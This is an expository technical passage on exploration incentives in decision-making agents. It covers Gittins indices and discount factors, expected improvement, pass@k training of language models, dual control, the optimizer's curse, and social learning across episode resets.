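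A low γ does limit the premium when the agent knows the range of possible payoffs. Among arms with a fixed but unknown mean and payoffs in a range of width R, the largest premium belongs to an arm whose first play reveals whether it will always pay the top or always the bottom of the range. Choosing the least favourable odds for such an arm gives

$$\text{premium}\ \le\ R\,\frac{\big(1-\sqrt{1-\gamma}\big)^2}{\gamma}\ \approx\ \frac{\gamma R}{4}\quad\text{for small }\gamma$$

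At γ = 0.1 this is 2.6% of the range, and at γ = 0.5 it is 17%. A designer who lowers γ to suppress exploration therefore needs to know how large the agent believes rewards could be. If the agent thinks that some untested option might yield a reward of a million, 2.6% of the range could outweigh any ordinary difference in expected reward.

### The patient limit

The premium behaves differently as γ approaches 1. In *A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices*, Daniel Russo considers an arm with normally distributed payoffs whose true mean has a posterior with mean μ and standard deviation σ. He proves that

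$$G=\mu+\Phi^{-1}(\gamma)\,\sigma+o(1)\quad\text{as }\gamma\to1$$

where Φ⁻¹(γ) is the γ-quantile of the standard normal distribution and o(1) is an error that shrinks to zero. In the limit, the index is the value that the arm's true mean has probability γ of falling below. At γ = 0.99 that is 2.33 standard deviations above the posterior mean.

Russo proves this by bounding the index with two simpler cases. For the upper bound, he lets the agent learn the arm's true mean after one play, which can only raise the index. For the lower bound, he restricts the agent to playing the arm a fixed number of times and then either quitting or staying forever. That number grows slowly as γ approaches 1, so that the trial reveals nearly everything about the mean while the payoff lost during the trial stays small compared with the possible gain. Both cases have the same limit, which doesn't depend on the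 noise in individual payoffs.

The approximation is poor at discount factors that designers might consider low. At γ = 0.5 the quantile equals the posterior mean, which would imply no premium, and below 0.5 it would imply a negative premium, although the true premium is never negative. Even at high γ the error shrinks slowly. A numerical solution of Russo's upper-bound case gives a premium of at most 0.90σ at γ = 0.9 and 1.72σ at γ = 0.99, while the quantile gives 1.28σ and 2.33σ. Russo stresses that the equivalence holds only as the effective horizon grows, and that bonuses based on quantiles can cause wasteful exploration if payoffs are very noisy relative to the time available.

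Chakravorty and Mahajan report another result of Kelly's, for arms that either succeed or fail. As γ approaches 1, the optimal strategy tends towards playing the arm with the fewest failures and breaking ties by the number of successes. Suppose one arm has 50 successes and one failure, and another is untried. Under uniform priors their expected success rates are 0.96 and 0.50, but a sufficiently patient agent plays the untried arm, because it has enough time ahead to make looking for an arm that almost never fails worthwhile.

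The agent eventually stops exploring, however patient it is. Chakravorty and Mahajan also note that an agent following the index eventually settles on one arm forever, and that with positive probability this arm is not the best one.

### γ applies to decisions, not to time

A common rule of thumb converts γ into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) decisions, the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² and so on. A discounting agent values endless play exactly as an agent that doesn't discount values a game in which the casino closes after each round with probability 1 − γ, and that game lasts 1/(1 − γ) rounds on average.

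The rule works well for the uniform-prior arm. At γ = 0.5 it gives two rounds, and the index is 0.559, compared with 0.556 for exactly two rounds. At γ = 0.75 it gives four rounds, and the index is 0.621, compared with 0.616 for exactly four. The rule is exact for an arm whose first play reveals everything, such as the jackpot arm.

But later rounds still count, so the rule does not describe a cut-off. *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) shows that, for payoffs between 0 and 1, the index falls by at most γᴺ/(1 − γᴺ) if the agent has to stop within N rounds. This bound is about 0.001 when N is 3 at γ = 0.1, 10 at γ = 0.5, 66 at γ = 0.9 and 687 at γ = 0.99. Edwards measured the actual error for the uniform-prior arm. At γ = 0.99, looking 100 rounds ahead gave an index that was 0.018 too low, and looking 400 rounds ahead gave one that was 0.0007 too low. *Multi-armed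 Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) cuts off its calculations for γ = 0.99 at 750 rounds.

γ applies to each decision, so it doesn't determine how far ahead an agent looks in hours or days. Suppose two agents both have γ = 0.9, but one decides every hour and the other every minute. By the rule of thumb, both look about ten decisions ahead, which is ten hours for the slower agent and ten minutes for the faster one. If each play is equally rewarding and informative for both, they have the same premium of 0.203 on the uniform-prior arm, so the faster agent is just as willing to explore.

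A designer might instead fix how much the agent discounts reward over an hour. If reward an hour from now has weight 0.5, an agent that decides hourly has γ = 0.5 and gives the uniform-prior arm an index of 0.559. An agent that decides every minute takes 60 steps in that hour, so its γ is the 60th root of 0.5, or 0.9885. Its horizon is about 87 decisions, and its index lies between the table's values for 0.9 and 0.99, which are 0.703 and 0.870. Making an agent decide more often without changing its preferences over clock time therefore raises the premium considerably, unless each play reveals correspondingly less.

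### Problems where the discount factor makes no difference

In some problems, a patient agent makes the same choices as a greedy one. In *A Class of Bandit Problems Yielding Myopic Optimal Strategies*, Banks and Sundaram (1992) studied two or more independent arms, each of which follows one of the same two reward distributions. The agent knows both distributions but not which one each arm follows. Banks and Sundaram proved that an arm's index rises strictly with the probability that it follows the better distribution. The arm's expected reward also rises with that probability, so the arm with the highest index always has the highest posterior mean. The greedy choice is therefore uniquely optimal at every γ, whatever the shapes of the two distributions.

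This result does not make the premium zero. Suppose each of several machines pays either 1 in every round or nothing. At γ = 0.9, a machine with a 0.5 chance of paying has an index of 0.909 and a premium of 0.409, while a machine with a 0.9 chance has an index of 0.989 and a premium of 0.089. The less certain machine has a much larger premium, but its index is still lower. An observer could not infer the agent's patience from these choices.

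The result requires every arm to have the same two possible distributions, so that a single probability describes the agent's whole belief about an arm. A known arm that pays 0.6 violates this condition by adding a third distribution. At γ = 0.9, an agent choosing between this arm and the machine with a 0.5 chance should try the machine, but a greedy agent takes the 0.6. In Feldman's problem exactly one arm was better, whereas Banks and Sundaram's arms are independent and could all be good or all be bad.

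Changing circumstances can also make greedy choices nearly optimal. Sarkar (1991), in *One-Armed Bandit Problems with Covariates*, analysed a doctor's choice between two treatments after seeing some relevant characteristic of each patient. He showed that the myopic rule is asymptotically optimal for maximising total discounted reward over an endless line of patients. A plausible explanation is that differences between patients lead a greedy doctor to use both treatments anyway, and so to get the information without giving anything up.

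### Preference, training setting and appearance

So far γ has been part of the agent's preferences. In machine learning, γ is often a training setting that determines how much credit an update gives an action for later rewards. Training at γ = 0.1 gives little credit for late rewards, but the finished system need not contain that number or calculate any discounted sum. Even learners trained at γ = 0 can act non-myopically. The index calculations describe the policy that would score best under the training objective, but training may find a different one.

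With a low γ, training also does little to correct errors in the premium. Suppose γ is 0.1, the known arm pays just over 0.5 and the other arm has a uniform prior. A greedy policy always takes the known arm and loses about 0.009 in discounted reward, out of a total of about 0.56. Training noise can easily hide a difference of under 2%. The system might end up greedy even though a small premium would be optimal, or it might explore much more than the objective justifies, if it learned to do so elsewhere and the extra exploration loses little reward.

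Observed behaviour is no better as a guide to an agent's γ. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe agents that are perfectly patient but look as if they discount. Each agent estimates a future reward by imagining it, which gives an unbiased but noisy signal s. The noise grows with the delay t. The agent also has a prior over rewards of that kind, with mean μ and variance σᵤ². By Bayes' rule, its estimate is

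$$\mu+D(t)\,(s-\mu),\qquad D(t)=\frac{1}{1+\alpha t}$$

when the variance of the noise is σ_ε²t, with α = σ_ε²/σᵤ². The further away the reward, the less the agent trusts its signal and the closer its estimate stays to the prior mean. If that mean is zero, the average estimate is the true reward multiplied by D(t), as though the agent had discounted it.

With α = 0.1, the agent gives a reward one step away an apparent weight of 0.91 and a reward 30 steps away a weight of 0.25. An observer who inferred γ = 0.91 from the first weight would expect the second to be 0.06. The agent's weights are hyperbolic, and no single γ reproduces them. Lattimore notes that the Gittins index theorem is false in general when discounting is not geometric. An observer therefore cannot fit a γ to this agent's choices and then use a table of Gittins indices to predict its exploration.

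Gabaix and Laibson's base model has a single irreversible choice between an early and a late reward, so it does not show how such an agent would value information. It does predict that the apparent impatience fades when agents have more experience, more intelligence or more time to think, and vanishes if they are fully informed. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys appeared to discount by 10% per second in an abstract task on a computer, but very little when the same timing was part of a foraging task. An agent that seems to have a low γ may therefore just be forecasting badly, and it could begin to act on distant rewards once its forecasts improve, without any change in its preferences.

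## One-step objectives that reward or penalise uncertainty

An agent in its last round can ignore uncertainty if its payoff is linear in reward, because then only an option's mean matters. If the payoff is curved, the spread matters too, even in the last round. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function (one that bends upward) over several outcomes is at least its value at the average outcome, and the average of a concave function is at most that value. A convex payoff can therefore make an uncertain option worth more than a certain option with the same mean, and a concave payoff can make it worth less.

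### Keeping the better of two results

Suppose an engineer has a design that scores 1.0 and has time to test one more. She will ship whichever scores higher, so her payoff is max(1.0, X), where X is the new design's score. This function is flat up to 1.0, because she can still ship the old design, and rises after that, so it is convex.

Let c be the best score so far, and let X follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The expected improvement is the average amount by which the test raises her final score:

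$$\mathrm{EI}=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(X-c,0)\big]=\int_{-z}^{\infty}(\mu-c+st)\,\varphi(t)\,dt=(\mu-c)\,\Phi(z)+s\,\varphi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu-c}{s}$$

Here φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. The integral comes from writing X as μ + st and keeping only the values of t that put X above c.

If the new design has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then z = −0.2 and the expected improvement is 0.153. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, z = −1 and the expected improvement is 0.008. She expects both designs to be worse than the one she has, but the expected improvement from testing the more uncertain one is about 18 times as large. It is also larger than the 0.108 expected from a design with a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

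This is consistent with the one-step proof, because the engineer still has to choose what to ship after her last test, and the max in her payoff represents that choice. In the two-round bandit, the value of information was D = E[max(λ, ν_X)] − max(λ, ν). Expected improvement has the same form when the uncertain option has the lower mean, with the exact score X in place of the updated estimate ν_X. It omits only the reward that a bandit agent gives up in the round when it tries the worse-looking arm.

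### What "myopic" means in optimisation and economics

Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for finding the best setting of something when each test takes a lot of time or money. The algorithm keeps a probability model of how the result depends on the setting, and picks its next test by maximising a score called an acquisition function. *FigBO* (2025) describes expected improvement as the most widely used acquisition function and calls it myopic. *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms* (2011) also calls it myopic, and defines the myopic strategy as the one that is optimal if we always assume we will stop after the next observation.

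A myopic optimiser in this sense can explore more than a greedy agent, which may return to its best-known option forever. An optimiser that maximises expected improvement does not do this, because, as *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) points out, expected improvement is zero wherever the algorithm has already taken a measurement, provided measurements are exact. The optimiser counts the chance that the current test finds a better design, and is short-sighted only in ignoring how the result would help it choose the next test.

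That omission can hurt performance. *Multi-fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (2023), a review, reports that researchers regard one-step rules as leaning towards exploitation. *Efficient Nonmyopic Bayesian Optimization via One-Shot Multi-Step Trees* (Jiang, Karrer and colleagues, 2020) reports that a version of expected improvement that looks several tests ahead performed better on a wide range of benchmarks. Papers disagree, though, about which rules are one-step, or myopic. The review counts information-based rules as one-step, while *FigBO* lists entropy search, an information-based rule, as non-myopic. *FigBO* also lists UCB and Thompson sampling as myopic, and both can choose an uncertain arm even in a final round, when learning is useless.

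Economists sometimes use "myopic" for an agent that only gathers information. *Optimal Learning from Multiple Information Sources* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2017) studies a decision-maker who observes one signal per period and must act at some unknown date. The myopic agent picks the signal that would help most if it had to act immediately afterwards.

In their main example, the agent wants to predict a quantity θ, and its loss is the square of its error. Each period it can read either a biased source, which shows θ + b plus noise, or a source about the bias, which shows b plus noise. Suppose θ, b and both noise terms each have variance 1. One reading of the biased source cuts the variance of the agent's belief about θ from 1 to 2/3. One reading about the bias leaves it at 1, because knowing the bias is useless without a biased reading to correct. The myopic agent therefore starts with the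 biased source, and after three readings (two of the biased source and one about the bias) the variance of its belief is 1/2.

Liang and colleagues prove that in this example a perfectly patient agent would choose the same signals in the same order, but this doesn't hold for every set of signals. In another example, the sources show 3θ + b and 5θ + 2b, again with noise of variance 1. The 5θ source is best for an immediate decision because one reading leaves θ with a variance of 0.167, against 0.182 for the 3θ source. But an agent that knew it would decide after two readings should read the 3θ source twice, for a variance of 0.143, while the myopic agent reads one of each and ends with 0.146. Even then, Liang and colleagues show that in the long run the two agents' counts of each signal differ by at most one.

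These signals carry no reward of their own, so the agent never gives anything up to learn. It also acts after it observes, like the engineer. When a paper reports that a "myopic" agent seeks information, it is worth checking whether the agent can still choose after the observation. If so, it has more than one decision left in the sense used for the one-step proof.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

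Developers often let a language model attempt a problem several times and keep any answer that passes an automatic check. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently at a rate p, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is concave in p, although it resembles the engineer's problem in being the expected maximum of k results, each 0 or 1. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) uses this concavity to show that when success rates vary, pass@k is at most what it would be if every rate equalled the average. The same inequality applies to an agent that is unsure of a single rate, so uncertainty about an option lowers the value of sampling it repeatedly.

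| Two attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Both on an option known to succeed half the time | 0.75 |
| Both on an option whose success rate could equally be anything from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| Both on an option that either always or never succeeds, with equal odds | 0.50 |
| One on each of two independent always-or-never options | 0.75 |
| One on an always-or-never option, one on the known option | 0.75 |

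A single attempt has a 0.5 chance of success in every case. When both attempts use the same option, and that option either always works or never works, they succeed or fail together, so the second adds nothing. Using two different options of this kind makes the failures independent again and brings the chance of at least one success back to 0.75. This is no higher than the chance with known options, so the agent has no reason to prefer uncertain ones, though it does have a reason not to use the same uncertain option for both attempts.

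A model can get this benefit by randomising. Suppose it can't tell which of two answers to a problem is right, and each has a 0.5 chance. If it always gives the same answer, it succeeds half the time, however many attempts it has. If it picks at random on each attempt, its chance of success is still 0.5 with one attempt but rises to 0.75 with two. Training on single attempts gives it no reason to keep both answers alive, and training on pass@2 does. The attempts happen in parallel, so the model learns nothing from one that it could use in another. (Paying for the best result of a multi-round episode is different, because there the agent sees each result before trying again.)

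### Training language models for pass@k

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models from the Qwen2.5 family on this objective. In its simplest form, their method has the model write many answers to a problem, sorts them into groups of k, and gives every answer in a group the reward of the group's best answer. They tested the models on Enigmata, a collection of logic and search puzzles, with these results in per cent:

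| Training | 7B pass@1 | 7B pass@k | 32B pass@1 | 32B pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 10.9 | 21.6 |
| Pass@1 | 12.9 | 21.3 | 45.2 | 56.0 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 44.5 | 57.4 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 | 40.6 | 46.8 | 57.9 |

The gains are large for the 7-billion-parameter model and small for the 32-billion-parameter one. Much of the smaller model's final gain came from cryptography puzzles, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9% once pass@1 training followed pass@k training. The larger model reached 95.8% on those puzzles with pass@1 training alone. Pass@k training may therefore have helped the smaller model learn to solve puzzles that the larger one could learn to solve without it.

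The variety among wrong answers stayed flat during pass@1 training on maze problems, but during pass@k training the model learned to give more varied answers when it was unsure. Chen and colleagues also tested whether the improvement came merely from rewarding some wrong answers, which pass@k training does whenever a wrong answer shares a group with a right one. Performance got worse when they flipped the reward on 10%, 30% or 50% of wrong answers during ordinary training.

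Walder and Karkhanis (2025) report in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, a Google DeepMind paper, that training with a higher k solved more and harder problems, and that lowering k during training improved both pass@k and pass@1. Their method restarted learning on difficult problem sets where pass@1 training stalled, which they think is probably due to better exploration.

Pass@k training can also make single attempts worse. Barakat and colleagues trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on pass@8 in five runs. On average, its pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while its pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. This is surprising because, on any one problem with independent attempts, pass@8 can rise only if pass@1 rises too.

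They argue that the conflict arises between problems. The slope of pass@k with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1), so training for pass@k weights each problem by this amount. At k = 8, a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets almost five million times the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. All problems share the same model parameters, so if changes that help on hard problems hurt on easy ones, average pass@1 falls. Whether pass@k training harms pass@1 depends on the problems. Chen and colleagues concluded that it does no harm, but in one of their own tests, on visual mathematics, pass@1 fell from 54.6% to 53.9%.

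*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) trained five policies together and took one answer from each, instead of making one model vary its answers. The policies shared a language model and differed only in small add-on sets of weights. Even a single policy that spreads its answers evenly over five types of solution wastes attempts by repeating types, and five attempts cover all five types less than 4% of the time.

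On Sudoku puzzles, the five policies together raised pass@5 from 74.2% to 80.3%. Giving a single policy five times as many add-on weights left pass@5 at 74.2%, so the extra capacity did not cause the gain. All five policies solved the same puzzle in only 6% of cases, and exactly one solved it in 44%. The policies specialised because Mahajan and colleagues rewarded the group for its best answer; they had added no bonus for diversity.

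In all these models, variety is a hedge against being wrong. It is not a sign of an uncertainty premium, because it would be just as valuable if the model learned nothing from its failed attempts.

### Caution and probing

Concave payoffs are common in control engineering, where the aim is usually to hit a target and the cost grows with the square of the miss. Suppose a controller picks an input u, the output is bu plus some noise, and the target is 1. The controller doesn't know the gain b, but it has an estimate μ with variance σ². Apart from a constant for the noise, its expected cost is

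$$\mathbb{E}\big[(bu-1)^2\big]=(\mu u-1)^2+\sigma^2u^2$$

and the input that minimises this is

$$u^*=\frac{\mu}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the estimate is 1, the best input is 1 when there is no uncertainty and 0.5 when the variance is 1. At that variance, an input of 0.5 has an expected cost of 0.5, while an input of 1 has an expected cost of 1, the same as doing nothing.

Klenske and Hennig (2015) derive a more general version of this rule in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* and contrast it with "certainty equivalence", the common practice of treating the estimate as exact. Engineers call the smaller input caution. It occurs here because the input multiplies the unknown gain, so a larger input also magnifies the effect of any error in the estimate. If the unknown were instead an offset added to the output, its variance would add the same penalty whatever the controller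 did, and the best input would depend only on the estimate. A concave payoff therefore discourages an agent from uncertain options only where the agent's choice affects how much uncertainty it takes on.

Probing works in the opposite direction. A controller probes when it chooses an input partly for what the response will reveal. Suppose the gain is either +1 or −1 with equal odds, and there is no noise. With one round left, any input u has an expected loss of 1 + u², so the controller should do nothing, which gives a loss of 1. With two rounds left, an input of 0.1 has an expected loss of 1.01 in the first round but reveals the sign of the gain, so the controller can hit the target exactly in the second. The expected total is 1.01, compared with 2 for doing nothing twice.

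The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum named this combination of steering and learning "dual control" in 1960. Klenske and Hennig note that the cautious rule is optimal for a controller with a one-step horizon, which never probes. Probing requires a horizon of at least two steps, as does the uncertainty premium.

If a designer applies the one-step rule repeatedly, caution can stop the controller from learning, which control engineers call the turn-off phenomenon. The controller with a gain of +1 or −1 would keep choosing an input of zero and never learn the sign. With a normally distributed gain, learning continues but can be very slow. For an estimate of 1 and a variance of 100, the cautious input is about 0.01, and if the noise has a variance of 1, one observation reduces the variance of the gain estimate only from 100 to 99. A designer who uses a short horizon and a concave payoff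 to keep an agent away from untested options may also keep it from learning about them.

Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a simple model with one unknown gain. They split the expected future cost into a part that the present input cannot change and a part that it can change through what the controller learns. The incentive to explore lies entirely in the second part.

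An input can affect how much the controller learns without affecting its expected future cost, in which case certainty equivalence (acting on the estimate alone) can still be optimal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) recounts a well-known theorem by Bar-Shalom and Tse, which held that certainty equivalence is optimal in a standard class of problems only if the controller's actions do not affect the accuracy of its estimates. Derpich and Yüksel later found a flaw in the proof and gave a counterexample.

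### The optimizer's curse

An agent that takes noisy estimates at face value can also favour uncertain options, even if its payoff is linear, it has only one decision left and it has no interest in learning. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option is more likely to be one whose value was overestimated, so the decision-maker should expect it to turn out worse than estimated.

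Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. If the true values lie one unit apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and still expects to be disappointed by 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 for this case. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced the mistake to their simulation and published a correction.)

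The curse favours uncertain options because larger errors produce more extreme estimates. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for five of them and 0.1 for the other five. An agent that picks the highest estimate will choose one of the poorly measured options about 95% of the time. It would seem to an observer to strongly prefer uncertainty, although it has no such preference.

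The curse raises the value only of options whose errors happen to be positive, whereas a premium raises the value of every uncertain option. The agent ignores an option with an unluckily low estimate, however little it knows about that option. Shortening the agent's horizon doesn't affect the curse, since the agent wasn't counting future reward anyway.

The Bayesian correction is to shrink each estimate towards the prior mean, as Gabaix and Laibson's agents do with their noisy forecasts. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate x has an error variance of s², the posterior mean is

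$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+s^2}\,(x-m)$$

so noisier estimates shrink more. With m = 0 and τ = 1, an estimate of 2 with an error standard deviation of 2 shrinks to 0.4. An estimate of 1 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.8. The more precise option now ranks first, although its raw estimate was half as large.

If the prior is right, ranking options by posterior mean removes the disappointment completely. The posterior mean is an option's average true value given all the estimates the agent has seen, so picking the option with the highest posterior mean introduces no further bias. Smith and Winkler describe the method as "disciplined skepticism". A greedy agent with a correct prior already ranks options this way.

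An agent whose prior is too wide shrinks its estimates too little. Suppose the agent in the last example believes τ is 3 when it is 1. It values the noisy option at 1.38 and the precise one at 0.97, so it goes back to choosing the noisy option, whose true value averages 0.4. With a completely flat prior, it doesn't shrink its estimates at all. It still ranks options by what it takes to be their posterior means, so its premium is zero by definition, but it suffers the full curse.

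When an agent has many similar options, it can estimate the prior from the options themselves. If the estimates have a variance of 5 and each has an error variance of 4, the true values must have a variance of about 1. Hierarchical Bayesian analysis is based on this idea. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, identifies that analysis as the common ground between Smith and Winkler's paper and one the post's author published a year later. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describes a related method for online experiments at Meta, where teams tend to launch whichever change tested best. In simulations and on Meta's own data, the method reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when some of its modelling assumptions were badly wrong.

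That works for a company with a long record of comparable experiments. *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, an essay from the effective altruism community about choosing which charitable projects to fund, objects to relying on Bayesian corrections where the uncertainty is large and poorly understood. The objection is strongest for options unlike anything the agent has tried, because the agent then has little basis for a prior and is least able to tell how far to shrink the estimates that need it most.

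## What episode resets remove and what can cross them

An agent that values only the reward in its own episode can still have a reason to explore in every round except the last. A designer who relies on resets wants that reason to end with the episode, so that the agent never gives up reward now to learn something useful only after the reset. Whether this works depends on what carries over from one episode to the next. The simplest case to analyse is when all the data carry over and none of the rewards do.

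### Agents that share data but not rewards

Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, model this as a series of agents. A new agent arrives at the start of each episode, makes m decisions and leaves. It sees every earlier choice and payoff, and follows the plan that is best for its own m rounds. In each round it can skip or play one of two arms, which either succeed or fail and have independent priors. Playing an arm carries a small penalty, so no agent plays an arm from which it expects to gain nothing. One of their intended examples is people who try several prompts on an AI system and then share their results.

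Three of the four requirements for a premium hold across the reset in this model: memory is perfect, the arms never change, and playing an arm is the only way to learn its reward. The fourth, that a later decision must matter to the agent, fails because an agent gains nothing from rounds after its own. If the agents explore too little, their objective is therefore the only possible cause.

Each agent is greedy when m = 1, but may open with the arm that looks worse when m is 2 or more. In an example from the paper, an agent has two rounds and scores only if both succeed. Its prior for one arm is equivalent to 2 successes and 9 failures, with a mean of 0.182. Its prior for the other is equivalent to 1 success and 5 failures, with a mean of 0.167. The chance of two successes in a row is 2/11 × 3/12 = 1/22 on the better-looking arm and 1/6 × 2/7 = 1/21 on the worse-looking one. (The paper misprints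 the second figure as 1/22.) The agent opens with the worse-looking arm because a success raises the estimate more for the arm with less data. It plays that arm again after a success and skips the second round after a failure.

This willingness has a limit. When the payoff depends only on the number of successes and costs are small, an agent never starts with an arm that would still look worse than the other after m − 1 further successes. The agent sees at most m − 1 payoffs before its last choice, so even if all of them were successes, that arm would still look worse.

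The two-round case shows how the proof works. If an agent opens with the weak arm, its best second play is the strong arm, whatever it saw in the first round. Playing the strong arm first and the weak arm second would have the same expected payoff. But after a success on the strong arm, the agent should play it again, so the reversed plan can be improved, and opening with the weak arm is not optimal.

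### How a group abandons the better arm

Suppose one of the arms is replaced with a known arm that pays 0.52 per round, the other has a uniform prior, and the small costs are ignored. Each agent has two rounds and wants the highest total. The first agent tries the uncertain arm because its two-round index of 0.556 is above 0.52. If that play fails, the arm's mean drops to 1/3 and its index for the next two-round agent is only 0.375. Even a success on the next play would raise the mean only to 0.5, which is still below 0.52. The next agent therefore takes the known arm and learns nothing about the uncertain one, so its successor faces the same choice and no later agent tries the uncertain arm.

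If the arm's true success rate is 0.9, the first play fails one time in ten, and the group then abandons the arm and loses 0.38 per round forever. Averaged over the prior, the abandoned arm is the better one in 23% of the cases where its first play fails. This alone produces an expected loss of about 0.037 per episode, which never shrinks.

A single agent with a hundred rounds left would keep trying the arm after one failure. It could play the arm ten more times and then settle on whichever arm looked better, for an expected total of about 52.6, compared with 52 for taking the known arm throughout. The group has far more than a hundred rounds ahead of it, but each member counts at most two of them.

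Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins prove that this can happen with two uncertain arms and any fixed m. Call the arm with the lower prior mean the underdog, and let its prior be worth α successes and β failures. After N straight failures and then m − 1 imagined successes, its mean would be

$$\frac{\alpha+m-1}{\alpha+\beta+N+m-1}$$

This is below the underdog's original mean of α/(α + β) whenever N is greater than (m − 1)β/α. The other arm started with a higher estimate, and with positive probability that estimate never falls as low as the underdog's original mean. If it never does, no later agent will choose the underdog after N early failures. The underdog may also truly be the better arm by a clear margin, and because the arms are independent, all of this can happen together.

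For a uniform prior, the smallest such N is m, so ten early failures are enough to make agents with ten rounds each give up, though they may give up sooner. In the example with the known arm, agents with three rounds each would also stop after a single failure.

The consequence is that regret, averaged over the prior, grows in proportion to the number of episodes, much faster than a good bandit algorithm's.

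The theorem covers every m ≥ 2 if the agent's payoff depends only on how many rounds succeed, as it does for an agent that cares about its total, its best round or its worst round. For payoffs that weight the rounds differently, the proof covers only m = 2. Selection costs must be small, except in some special cases, such as when the agent cares only about its best or worst round. The result extends to more than two arms if two of them look much better than the rest.

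There are exceptions, such as when agents cannot skip and care only about their best round. After a success, an agent has nothing more to gain, so it doesn't mind what it plays next. If it breaks this tie by picking at random, every arm keeps getting some plays, and the group learns which is better. No agent has given up anything for this information, and none has any premium at that point.

The proof gives only a lower bound on the probability of failure, and that bound shrinks exponentially as m grows. Banihashem and colleagues leave open how the true probability depends on m, so a designer cannot use their result to work out how long an episode must be before lock-in becomes rare.

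### One decision each

Agents that each make one decision can fail even when they share a lot of evidence. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that all see the same N₀ initial samples of each of two arms and each pick the arm with the higher average. One obvious way to fail is that every initial sample of the better arm is a failure, so nobody chooses it. If that arm's true success rate is 0.55, the chance that 100 initial samples all fail is about 2 in 10³⁵.

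They proved that failure is far more common. If the arms' true rates differ by less than about 1/√N₀, the probability that no agent ever chooses the better arm is at least of order 1/√N₀. For 100 samples, that is 0.1 times an unspecified constant. Failure only requires that the better arm's initial average is somewhat below its true rate and that the other arm's average never falls below that initial average.

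If agents overrate an arm, they play it and its average comes down, but they don't play an arm they underrate, so its low estimate stays.

Adding a fixed amount of optimism reduces the problem but does not remove it. The 2023 paper allows an agent to value an arm anywhere within √(η/n) of its average, where n is the number of times anyone has played it. The probability of failure is then at least e^(−O(η)), so it stays positive for any fixed η. UCB avoids this because its bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds. An agent with m rounds also has a limited bonus, set by its own interest, so the result for longer episodes is less surprising than it may seem. Pessimistic agents fail about as often as neutral ones in much the same conditions.

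A small, fixed share of agents who are optimistic enough helps the others a great deal, because their choices supply data that even pessimistic agents can use. A designer could therefore limit exploration to a few episodes.

Together, these results confirm that a reset can remove the motive to explore for later episodes, even when later agents inherit every observation. But they also show that a system of episode-bound agents can settle permanently on a worse option, and that no agent's own objective gives it a reason to correct this.

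### When greedy agents learn anyway

In both papers, each agent faces the same choice. If circumstances vary, greedy agents can collect the missing data by accident. This may happen with the greedy doctor in Sarkar's problem, whose patients differ.

Suppose each agent sees a number x, either +1 or −1, before it chooses between two arms. The first arm pays 0.5x. The second pays bx, where b is 0.9 but agents estimate it at 0.2. When x is +1, a greedy agent expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.2 from the second, so it takes the first. When x is −1, it expects −0.5 and −0.2, so it takes the second and gets −0.9. That payoff reveals b, so the next time x is +1, a greedy agent takes the second arm and gets 0.9.

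The change in x made the neglected arm the greedy choice. Because the payoff was proportional to x, what the agents learned in one situation carried over to the other. Banihashem and colleagues cite proofs by Kannan, Bastani, Raghavan and others that greedy algorithms do well when rewards are linear and contexts are diverse, but call these assumptions very strong. Greedy choice also works reasonably well in some problems with very many nearly optimal arms, where settling on a slightly worse one loses little.

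### Memory kept between episodes

An episode reset can restore the environment without resetting the agent. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) deliberately used this in one of the first methods for meta-reinforcement learning. The method trains a recurrent neural network, whose memory is a set of numbers, called a hidden state, that it carries from step to step. It groups episodes into trials, and within a trial the task stays the same and the hidden state carries over from one episode to the next. Each new trial starts with a new task and a blank hidden state.

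The hidden state carries memory across episodes, and the task stays the same. These two conditions would not be enough to encourage exploration that pays off in later episodes if training credited each action only with reward from its own episode. Duan and colleagues therefore also changed the objective to total discounted reward over the whole trial. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as an implicit need to explore quickly, since that raises reward in later episodes.

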